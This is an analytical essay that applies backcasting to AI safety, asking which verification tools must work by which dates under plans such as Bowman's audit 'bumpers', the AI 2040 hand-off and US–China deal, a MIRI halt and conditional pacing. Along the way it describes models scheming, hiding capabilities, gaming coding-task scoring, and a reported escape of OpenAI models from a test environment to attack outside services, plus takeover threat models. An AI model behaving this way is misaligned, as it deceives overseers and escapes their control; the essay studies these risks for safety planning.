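# Working backward from a safe AI transition: which verification tools are needed, and by when

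## What backcasting is, and what the verification tools are for

Backcasting is a planning method that starts from a desired future and works back to the steps it requires and the dates by which they must happen. Energy analysts developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for problems where present trends led to outcomes nobody wanted. It could also be applied to the arrival of highly capable AI. A safe transition to such systems, meaning one without a catastrophe or a lasting loss of human control, would depend on people being able to check things such as what an AI system can do, whether it has aims its makers didn't intend, and what a rival's data centres are being used for. Some of the tools for checking exist, and others are little more than proposals. The questions are which tools must work by which date, and whether research is moving fast enough to deliver them.

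Suppose that in 2028 a company wants to hand most of its research over to an AI system, and a regulator has to allow or forbid it. The regulator would like to know whether the system is hiding anything. If a reliable test for that arrives in 2032, it will be too late to help, because the regulator will have already decided using the evidence available in 2028. The regulator may not get a second try, since some consequences of a wrong decision might be permanent.

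A verification tool is a method for checking a claim about an AI system, or about how computing power is used, without relying on the claimant's word. The claimant may be a company, a government, or the AI system itself, which will give an account of its intentions if asked.

### Planning backward

*Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) traces backcasting to the "normative forecasting" of the 1960s, in which planners set a goal first and then identified the technology needed to reach it, as with the Apollo space programme. During the 1970s the American energy analyst Amory Lovins used what he called backwards-looking analysis to work out "soft energy paths", routes to an energy system built on efficiency and renewable sources. John Robinson, working in Canada, coined the term "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which recommends setting policy goals and then determining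 how to meet them. His *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (1990) proposed the method for changes 20 to 100 years ahead.

Robinson's version has six steps. The planner determines the objectives, turns them into specific goals, constraints and targets, and describes the present system. The planner then specifies the exogenous variables, which affect the outcome but are outside the planner's control, builds a scenario that connects the present to the target, and works out the scenario's impacts. Later authors reordered and renamed the steps, but most still put the objective first.

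Backcasting means working out how to reach a given target, or in Robinson's words "how desirable futures can be attained", without judging how likely that future is. Forecasters predict what will happen, and other scenario writers explore what could happen. The case for backcasting is strongest when current trends are the problem. Mander and colleagues (2008) argue that climate change calls for responses that shift society away from its long-term trends, and scenarios that extend today's main drivers are poorly suited to finding such responses.

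Damsø and colleagues tried the method on the Danish region of Zealand, with the target that by 2050 the region should run entirely on its own renewable energy. Demand for energy was 96 petajoules in 2008 and, left unchecked, would reach 187 by 2050. The local renewable sources they could quantify came to only 129. Savings and efficiency measures, however, could bring demand down to 75 petajoules, which the local supply would cover, though conversion losses complicated the comparison. The plan therefore depended on those measures. Comparing the target with the available means revealed this, which neither a demand forecast nor a survey of promising turbines would have done.

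New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends backcasting for issues where the route to the desired future, or its feasibility, is unclear, but warns that planners should first map the range of possible futures separately. Otherwise the future they choose will look much like the present. AI adds a further difficulty. The Danish planners in Zealand could choose 2050 as their target year, but nobody chooses the year in which AI systems become able to do serious harm. Governments or companies might delay it, but for most planners the speed of AI progress is one of Robinson's exogenous variables. A backcast for AI therefore has to include a forecast of that progress, which may cover only a few years, whereas Robinson had decades in mind.

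### The net-zero roadmap

The best-known backcast in use today is *Net Zero by 2050* (2021), published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. It sets out a path for the world's energy sector to stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, on balance, by the middle of the century. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) also includes forward-looking scenarios. Two of its three main scenarios start from fixed conditions and project what follows, while the third lays out a path to set goals. The 2026 edition keeps this arrangement. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* that the new outlook has the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, while its net-zero scenario "works backwards" from a limit of 1.5°C in 2100.

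The IEA derived milestones for earlier years from the fixed end date. Its 2023 update of the roadmap called for the world to triple renewable power capacity to 11,000 gigawatts by 2030, double the yearly rate of improvement in energy intensity (energy used per unit of economic output), and cut the energy sector's methane emissions by 75%. Electric cars would make up two thirds of new car sales by then. By 2035, advanced economies would have to emit 80% less than in 2022, and the rest of the world 60% less. Anyone can compare these figures with actual progress each year and see which parts of the plan are behind schedule.

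The agency also estimated how much of the plan depends on technologies not yet on the market. In 2021, they accounted for nearly half of the emissions reductions required in 2050, and in the 2023 update the share was around 35%. These shares measure how far the end state depends on invention, not how many technologies are missing or how likely they are to fail to appear. The drop between editions shows that invention is happening. The dependence also comes late in the schedule, because measures available today deliver more than 80% of the cuts due by 2030. Planners of AI verification may have less time, because some of the checks they would want first are ones that researchers do not yet know how to do well.

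Even a technology that already exists can be deployed too late. Electricity grids are old technology, but the IEA warns that building one can take more than a decade, much of it spent on permits, and the roadmap requires about 2 million kilometres of new lines every year to 2030. Lead time is the time between starting work on something and having it tested, installed and accepted, so a laboratory result completes only the first part of it.

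Progress on clean energy since 2021 has been uneven. *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, by the American energy research organisation RMI, finds that fast-improving clean technologies have far exceeded scenarios based on current or stated policies, but that the world is still well behind the net-zero path. An average rate of progress would hide both facts, which is a reason to assess verification tools one at a time.

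When the interim dates slipped, the IEA kept the 2050 end date and accepted a higher peak temperature. *Acting now to limit overshoot* (IEA, 2025) says that exceeding 1.5°C had become "inevitable". In its scenario, warming peaks at around 1.65°C about 2050 and falls back below the limit by 2100, with help from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which the agency describes as expensive and unproven at scale. Evans puts the peak in the 2026 edition at 1.7°C. Such overshoot is harmful, but planners can at least model a return below the limit. A loss of control over AI systems may allow no such recovery, so a plan that lets its dates slip would need to explain what happens between the missed date and the tool's late arrival.

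### What there is to check

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (billions or more) that determine its output for any input. In training, a computer program repeatedly adjusts the weights, using enormous quantities of text and other data and many practice tasks, so that the model's outputs score better by some measure. Running the model after training is called inference. A chatbot's answers are produced by inference, as is each step an AI agent takes on a task. Training and inference both use large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power is usually called "compute".

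Training determines a model's weights, so a developer can have all of them and still not know why the model behaves as it does. A model that scored well in training may have learned the aim its developers intended or a different aim that earned the same score. In the second case the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment may not be visible in ordinary use, and a model that understood its situation well enough might behave well while it believed it was being observed.

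Three families of tool bear on all this, and they support different conclusions.

- **Interpretability** is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and a working version would let someone conclude that a model has no hidden aim of a given kind, whatever it says about itself.
- **Evaluation** means testing what a model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its propensities), and a working version would let someone conclude that a model cannot carry out some dangerous task, or will not attempt it under conditions like those of the test.
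- **Compute verification** means checking where AI chips are and what they are being used for, and a working version would let someone conclude that nobody is conducting a large training run in breach of a promise or a treaty.

None of these tools can replace the others. A complete inventory of the world's chips would not reveal the aims of the models running on them, and inspectors who perfectly understood one model's aims could still know nothing about a second model in a building they had never heard of.

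### Checking a model, a company or a state

Checking a model is harder for an outsider than for its developer. The developer has the weights, the training records and the engineers, and has no reason to suspect itself of swapping the files, so its difficulty is scientific. An outsider has the same difficulty and several others, such as finding out whether the model under test is the one customers will get, whether the developer left out an awkward result, and whether it has another model that it did not mention.

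The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, covers what outsiders can verify about AI developers and their models. It judges present interpretability techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to other parties. According to the brief, though, outsiders could verify now or soon how much compute a developer has, how it divides that compute between training and inference, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed the safety-testing protocol it announced. How much can be learned from confirming that a developer ran the agreed tests still depends on how good those tests are.

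The board describes four ways of checking a developer: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what it has been doing, and legal protection for employees who report that their employer's claims are untrue. They differ in how much trust they require. Auditors need the developer to give them access. Confidential computing, which the newest chips support, lets a developer and an evaluator run a program that both have read and agreed on, using the developer's secret model and the evaluator's secret test questions. Each side learns only the final score. The board doubts that this secrecy would hold against everything a determined state could do.

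Verification between rival states is more demanding still. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips or put a backdoor in the monitoring equipment, and each would worry that inspections revealed where its data centres are and what they can do. Experts disagree about whether hardware could meet these demands. The optimists whom the board cites expect production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists think it impossible. Given this disagreement, a single completion date for "compute verification" would mean very little. A method might be ready for a company to check its own data centre years before two governments would rely on it for their security, so any date should specify who is checking whom.

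### Saying how mature a tool is

"Ready" is a vague word in research. Engineers have a standard way to measure it, the technology readiness level, a nine-step scale that NASA developed in the 1970s. The US Department of Defense has used it in procurement since the early 2000s, and in 2010 the European Commission advised the research projects it funds to adopt it.

| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
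| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principle |
| 2 | Someone has worked out a concept for using it |
| 3 | An experiment has shown that the concept can work |
| 4 | The technology works in the laboratory |
| 5 | The technology works in a realistic setting |
| 6 | A prototype of the system works in a realistic setting |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real operating environment |
| 8 | The complete system has passed its qualification tests |
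| 9 | The system has proved itself in actual use |

The IEA tracks progress this way. Its clean energy guide covers more than 600 technologies, and *A critical driver of energy progress* describes a separate tracker for 18 milestones that the agency considers achievable by 2030. *Energy innovation enters security-focused phase as batteries dominate patent landscape* (2026) reports 50 upgrades in readiness level among the emerging technologies the IEA follows.

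A detector meant to flag when a model is lying has reached level 3, or perhaps 4, if it works on a small model that researchers trained to lie. To reach level 6, a prototype would have to work on a model as large as those companies sell, against lies that the researchers did not plant. At level 9, it would have a record of catching real cases inside a company. Papers tend to report results at the early levels, but decisions like the regulator's in 2028 require tools at the last two or three.

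The scale fits AI imperfectly. It has no time axis, so two tools at level 4 may be one year and fifteen years from use. Unlike a battery, a detector can also drop a level or two without being changed, because one that passed on last spring's models may fail on this autumn's. And a realistic setting for a verification tool has to include someone trying to defeat it. Running a chip monitor for a year among honest operators is a useful test of whether it breaks down, but not of whether it works against operators who try to cheat.

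With those allowances, the exercise runs in this order:

1. Choose the end state, since competing plans for a safe transition call for different checks, and list what someone must be able to verify in it.
2. Set a need date for each tool, the date by which it must be working in place for the plan to hold.
3. Assess how mature each tool is and how fast it is improving.
4. Estimate its readiness date, when it is likely to be working in place, from the pace of past programmes and from the people, money and hardware available.
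5. Compare the two dates, work out how much faster the research would have to go, and find the bottleneck.
6. Decide what to do about the tools that will be late.

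## Choosing the end state and listing what must be checked

The list of tools depends on the end state. The planners in Zealand had agreed on a single target, but people who plan for highly capable AI have not. Some want companies to keep building and to catch bad models before they do serious damage, while others want governments to halt development for decades. Catching bad models requires some way of seeing inside them, whereas enforcing a halt mostly requires knowing where the world's AI chips are.

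In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two acceptable endings. "Victory" means avoiding a loss of control while gaining the main benefits of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work). "Costly non-failure" means avoiding a loss of control by giving up some of those benefits. A plan may also aim for a "waystation", an intermediate point such as a global pause that should make the rest of the path easier.

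Carlsmith compares ways of reaching the end state by three factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back when safety requires it. The aim is to build no system more powerful than people know how to build safely. Carlsmith's analogy is an expedition into a dark cave partly covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and they need the self-control to wait until the way is clear (capability restraint).

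Verification tools mostly help developers see risks, but restraint depends on them too. If several rival developers are building advanced AI, none will want to stop unless it can see that the others have stopped. How much of each factor is needed depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Nobody knows this, so every plan rests partly on a guess about how hard it will be.

Choosing an end state is also a bet on how much political will there will be. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five plans by the political and corporate will they require, and estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with the most will and 75% with almost none. These are one researcher's judgements, but they help explain why people keep working on plans they consider second best.

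### Catching misaligned models in time

In the 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman expects that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time, because a proper science of it could take many years and competition makes developers unlikely to wait. He proposes instead that a developer build many ways of noticing a misaligned model, like the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter.

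The developer audits a model several times during training, with methods ranging from examining its internal workings to trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appears, engineers look for the cause, rewind the training far enough to remove it, change something and try again. Once a model passes, the company releases it and keeps monitoring it. In a small example from Bowman, tests of partly trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 showed the model gaming the scoring of coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

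The plan assumes that the loop will end after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model that passes is then very likely to be aligned. Bowman admits that this hypothesis is uncertain. No single method is reliable enough, but Bowman expects about six good ones to suffice for systems of roughly human-expert ability.

That works only if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose each of six methods misses 30% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, about one misaligned model in 1,400 gets past all six. But if one misaligned model in twenty has a trait that defeats every method, the combined miss rate can't fall below 5%. A developer whose training kept producing misaligned models would then have a better than even chance of passing one by the fourteenth attempt. Bowman acknowledges that with excellent versions of all the methods, the loop might run thousands of times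 without much harm, but with only two or three of them, a handful of attempts could end in failure.

So the developer has to check that its own tests work. Bowman suggests that researchers who know all the defences build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past them. If they succeed, the defences need work, but if they fail, the developer has learned less, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

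The essay covers only early systems with about human-level ability. Bowman expects its assumptions to start failing once AIs are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, and hopes that automated researchers will be helping by then. In Carlsmith's terms this is a waystation, and the steps after it still have to be planned.

One company's audits also don't cover its competitors' models or prevent model theft. In an earlier essay, a checklist of what success would involve, Bowman called for security that could stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. That may not be enough, since a model that greatly speeds up AI research is something a state would use its most sophisticated attacks to steal. Somebody therefore has to check that the weights are secure, and none of the three families of tools does that.

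### Pausing, then handing over to AIs

A second plan comes from an alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026. The roadmap is for a world in which governments do little, but a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and will spend much of that lead on safety.

The company prepares while its models are still too weak to be a major danger. Once they are speeding up its research about threefold, it also puts them to work on safety. When they are just capable enough to take over the job entirely, it stops increasing their general capabilities and uses the pause to make them trustworthy. It then hands over the job, and from that point AIs do nearly all the work of developing their successors and make the strategic decisions.

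Before the pause, the company needs to know that its models have reached the necessary level and have not gone far past it. If a model hid some of its abilities, the company would underestimate its level. Before the hand-off, the company needs to know that the models aren't scheming, that is, pretending to share its aims while working against them. It also needs to know that they have good judgement on questions whose answers people can't check, such as whether a new alignment method will work on a much smarter system, because even an honest AI could be wrong about them.

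Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 essay by Greenblatt and Stastny, describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference". AIs that start inside the basin would use their position to improve their own alignment and wisdom, and so would become safer to rely on over time. This means the first AIs don't have to be perfect, but it barely lowers the standard of evidence. The company still has to know whether its AIs are inside the basin, and it may not be able to reverse its decision to defer to them.

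The main weakness is the shortage of time. The pause can't last longer than the company's lead, and the AIs will need some of that lead after the hand-off. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that a few months would probably not be enough. Since a misaligned model might hide its misalignment, developers wouldn't quickly learn that a fix had failed, and the time spent on several halts and restarts would add up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt the approach more generally in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think early AIs might be unable to solve the alignment problem, while AIs clever enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build.

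The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of its plan, but presents the plan as the best use of limited resources.

### A verified deal between the United States and China

Plan A, the main scenario of *AI 2040*, is a recommendation by AI Futures Project, not a prediction. In this scenario, a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal bans runaway progress driven by automated research, makes AI research public, lets other companies and countries catch up, and keeps the build-up of computing power reversible. If the deal fails, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing.

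Because neither government would trust the other, each must be able to confirm where new chips go, where the existing ones are, and what all of them are doing, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan estimates that the two sides could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Together, these estimates give an unusually definite standard of evidence. The chip count can miss about 1.5%, provided the deal achieves its purpose within about ten years. If the count missed more, the safe period would be shorter.

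Claims about the AIs themselves need to be checked later. In the mid-2030s both countries pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. At first the inspectors need to know only that these AIs can't escape from their data centres. Before people rely on the AIs' research, they need evidence that the AIs are honest, and before building superintelligence they would want something close to proof that it will be safe. According to Kokotajlo, the pause can continue indefinitely if they don't get it.

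Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that being able to check a deal does not make anyone want it. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Friedman adds that both governments would have to trust the initial declarations, the equipment and the people who settle disputes, so the arrangement is not really "trustless".

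*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related criticism that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. When the two countries in the scenario disagree about a new technique, their presidents argue and threaten each other until one gives way. Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect a missile launch, whereas the warning sign of an AI breakout might be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. In the discussion that follows, one of the plan's authors replies that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present, and invites better proposals.

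The people who must act on a clear warning may not want to hear it. The plan describes several ways it could fail, and in many of them the monitoring works. For example, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or officials approve a safety argument because they want the project to succeed. Better instruments help with this only up to a point. Agreeing before the tests which results will count as a failure would also help, so that nobody can argue about what an awkward result means after seeing it.

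Plan A is unlikely to be adopted, by its authors' own estimates. 80,000 Hours reports that they give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it is adopted. Friedman reports individual estimates of 3–15% for adoption and a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. At those odds, a tool useful only to Plan A would be a poor investment, but chip tracking would also serve smaller agreements. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections, including managed access to declared civilian data centres and shared tests for specific catastrophic capabilities. Such a deal needs far less than a near-complete census of the world's chips.

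*Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A could lead to surveillance on an unprecedented scale, because governments could monitor most AI use and most of the economy would run on AI. The author who replied thinks the plan would still work if far more use were private. Citizens would then also need some way to confirm that it was private.

### A halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. They consider alignment research too immature for any plan that involves continued AI development, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

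The treaty limits the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

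Limits on computing power would not be enough by themselves. On past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a banned model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty is signed would need less than 10²² after about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and could then be trained without anyone's approval. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable. Governments would enforce this ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower protection, which the authors think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

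This ban is the hardest part to check, and it divides people who agree about the danger. In an AI Futures Project discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader complained that Plan A doesn't stop researchers from sharing discoveries. One of the plan's authors answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant said that if discoveries were kept between the two governments and both knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, each could do it in secret. A contributor to the scenario favoured restricting the supply of chips and letting research continue, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Inspectors would then watch factories more closely than researchers.

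MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for a treaty does not exist, and they propose reaching one in stages, beginning with transparency measures. They also accept that authoritarian governments could misuse the treaty's powers, but think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

Tools for looking inside models matter for ending the halt but play little part in enforcing it. The suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence.

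### Slowing down only if a threshold is crossed

*Pacing* means limiting the speed of the riskiest AI development without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The signatories believe that automated research could advance AI faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the request.

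They ask for the ability to slow down but do not say when to use it. Fortune (2026) called the language "slightly vague" and suggested that the companies' recent experience with regulators might be the reason. Officials had already made OpenAI delay the full release of one model because of its capabilities.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to make the idea more precise by proposing that experts identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into serving customers, developing applications or making further automation safer. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today. IFP favours preparations that have few downsides if the danger proves small, such as transparency rules, a consortium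 to develop verification technology, and a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify.

This plan requires someone to measure how far a company has automated its research and how much faster its models are improving as a result. Someone must also confirm that computing power really moved to the permitted uses. Competitors would want to know this as much as governments would, because a company that merely relabelled its research could overtake the ones that complied.

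MIRI thinks waiting for a threshold is a mistake because no one can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as further training. IFP replies, in effect, that slowing progress also does harm, such as delaying medical treatments, and that people who disagree about the danger might still agree on what to do if a specific threshold is crossed. That reply is reasonable if the measurement gives enough warning. If progress accelerates sharply, a threshold that looked cautious when it was set could be crossed before officials finish confirming the measurement.

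### What each plan requires

Few of these papers specify how strong the evidence must be, so most entries in the last column come from considering what would happen if the check were wrong.

| Plan | Claim to be checked | Who must be convinced | Tool family | How strong the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching misaligned models | The model has no hidden aim that could cause severe harm | The developer, then any regulator | Interpretability, evaluation | Several imperfect methods agree |
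| Catching misaligned models | The methods do not share a blind spot | The developer | Evaluation, using deliberately misaligned models | Skilled attackers keep failing |
| Catching misaligned models; hand-off | Nobody can steal the weights | The developer and its government | Security testing, outside the three families | Holds against a state's best attack |
| Hand-off | The models are capable enough to take over, but not far beyond that | The company's leaders | Evaluation | Precise, even if a model hides its abilities |
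| Hand-off | The models are not scheming and have good judgement | The company's leaders | Interpretability, evaluation | Very strong, as the decision may be irreversible |
| US–China deal | Nearly all chips are declared and used as agreed | Both governments | Compute verification | No more than about 1.5% missing, despite attempts to cheat |
| US–China deal | Governments are not reading private conversations | The public | Compute verification with privacy protection | Independent experts can confirm it |
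| US–China deal | Expert-level AIs are honest, and superintelligence would be safe | Both governments | Interpretability, evaluation, perhaps mathematical proof | Rises at each stage, ending near certainty |
| Halt | No one is training a model above the limit | All member states | Compute verification | Finds even small groups of hidden chips |
| Halt | No one is doing banned research | All member states | Interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, outside the three families | Likely to expose a serious project early |
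| Halt | Alignment methods work well enough to lift the ban | World leaders | Interpretability, evaluation | A record of several years and expert consensus |
| Conditional pacing | Automated research has crossed a threshold | Governments and competitors | Evaluation, company records | Early and clear enough to justify a costly response |
| Conditional pacing | Computing power has moved to permitted uses | Competitors, then rival states | Compute verification | Can tell research from service to customers |

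Every plan except conditional pacing requires a test for hidden aims. Under conditional pacing, developing that test might be one use of the extra time. A developer catching its own mistakes needs the test before releasing its next powerful model, while the signatories of a halt could wait decades. A treaty can't take effect until compute verification works, but the two company plans can start without it.

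All five plans assume that AI could soon become extremely powerful. Others see it as a normal technology that will spread slowly, because businesses must reorganise, workers must learn new methods, and regulators must approve risky uses. If they are right, there will be time to correct many mistakes as they appear. The urgent checks would then be on AI in use, such as whether a medical system works in an ordinary hospital and whether companies report accidents. Near-complete chip tracking and proof of alignment could wait, and some of it might never be worth doing. Comments from Astral Codex Ten readers include a wish that Plan A had covered in more depth a world where AI's self-improvement stalls, and a warning that ordinary market forces could lead to bad outcomes even without superintelligence.

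AI may spread slowly through hospitals and much faster through the companies that make it, since they can adopt their own tools immediately. Kokotajlo complains that these companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. A reliable measure of how much AI research is automated, and how much the automation speeds it up, would help settle which of these views is right and would be useful under both.

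## Setting the dates

A backcast for AI has to count back from an event, not from a chosen year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a poor choice of event because forecasters mean different things by it. Demis Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, while the latest forecast from Shane Legg, his fellow DeepMind co-founder, is for "Minimal AGI". There is also no particular decision that anyone has to make on the day a system meets either definition. A tool's need date should come from the capability that forces a decision, such as whether to let an AI take over a company's research.

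### Which threshold starts the clock

For most of the plans, that capability is AI R&D automation, meaning AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The AI Futures Project forecasts three high levels of this automation. A leading company with an Automated Coder would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A leading company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

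Trouble could start earlier than any of these. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility of AI research speeding up a great deal before it was fully automated. Anthropic's safety policy does have a threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is a plausible cause.

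Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The warning may have been due sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after mid-July.

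Verification tools are also needed before a model's public release, because a company can use the model for its own research long before selling it, and the model can do harm in the meantime. IFP reports that in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A check scheduled for the day of public release would have come too late. This report therefore uses "arrival" to mean the first internal use of a system with the capability in question.

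### How fast AI research is already moving

The best evidence on the present pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

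METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

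*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", and METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

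Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Well-specified tasks are also the ones a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

Outsiders cannot check the central finding and have to rely on METR's word for it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR itself had more than Anthropic's word to go on. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

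Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, tests public models independently. According to IFP, its results showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In September, Epoch AI estimated the long-run trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress.

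Much of the disagreement probably comes from which models each group could see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That reading no longer fits once the company's internal models are included. METR's lower figure for all developers together is harder to interpret. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

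So the two groups agree that capabilities are rising fast, and since November both have data above the old trend. They have not agreed on the size of the speed-up, and one record score is weak evidence that the trend has steepened. The next estimate may be harder to make because Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the research abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

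### Current forecasts

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. This is a claim about how early the change could come, not when it is most likely, and dramatic acceleration without full automation would satisfy it. The company's earlier predictions were vaguer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" before it could estimate the probability of one of them, which it put at about 6%.

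IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal in October 2026, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Digg reported that Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50% in November, with a provisional estimate of 65%. These are well-informed opinions, but none has a published method that someone else could rerun.

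The AI Futures Project publishes its methods. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. METR's assessment was the main reason. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

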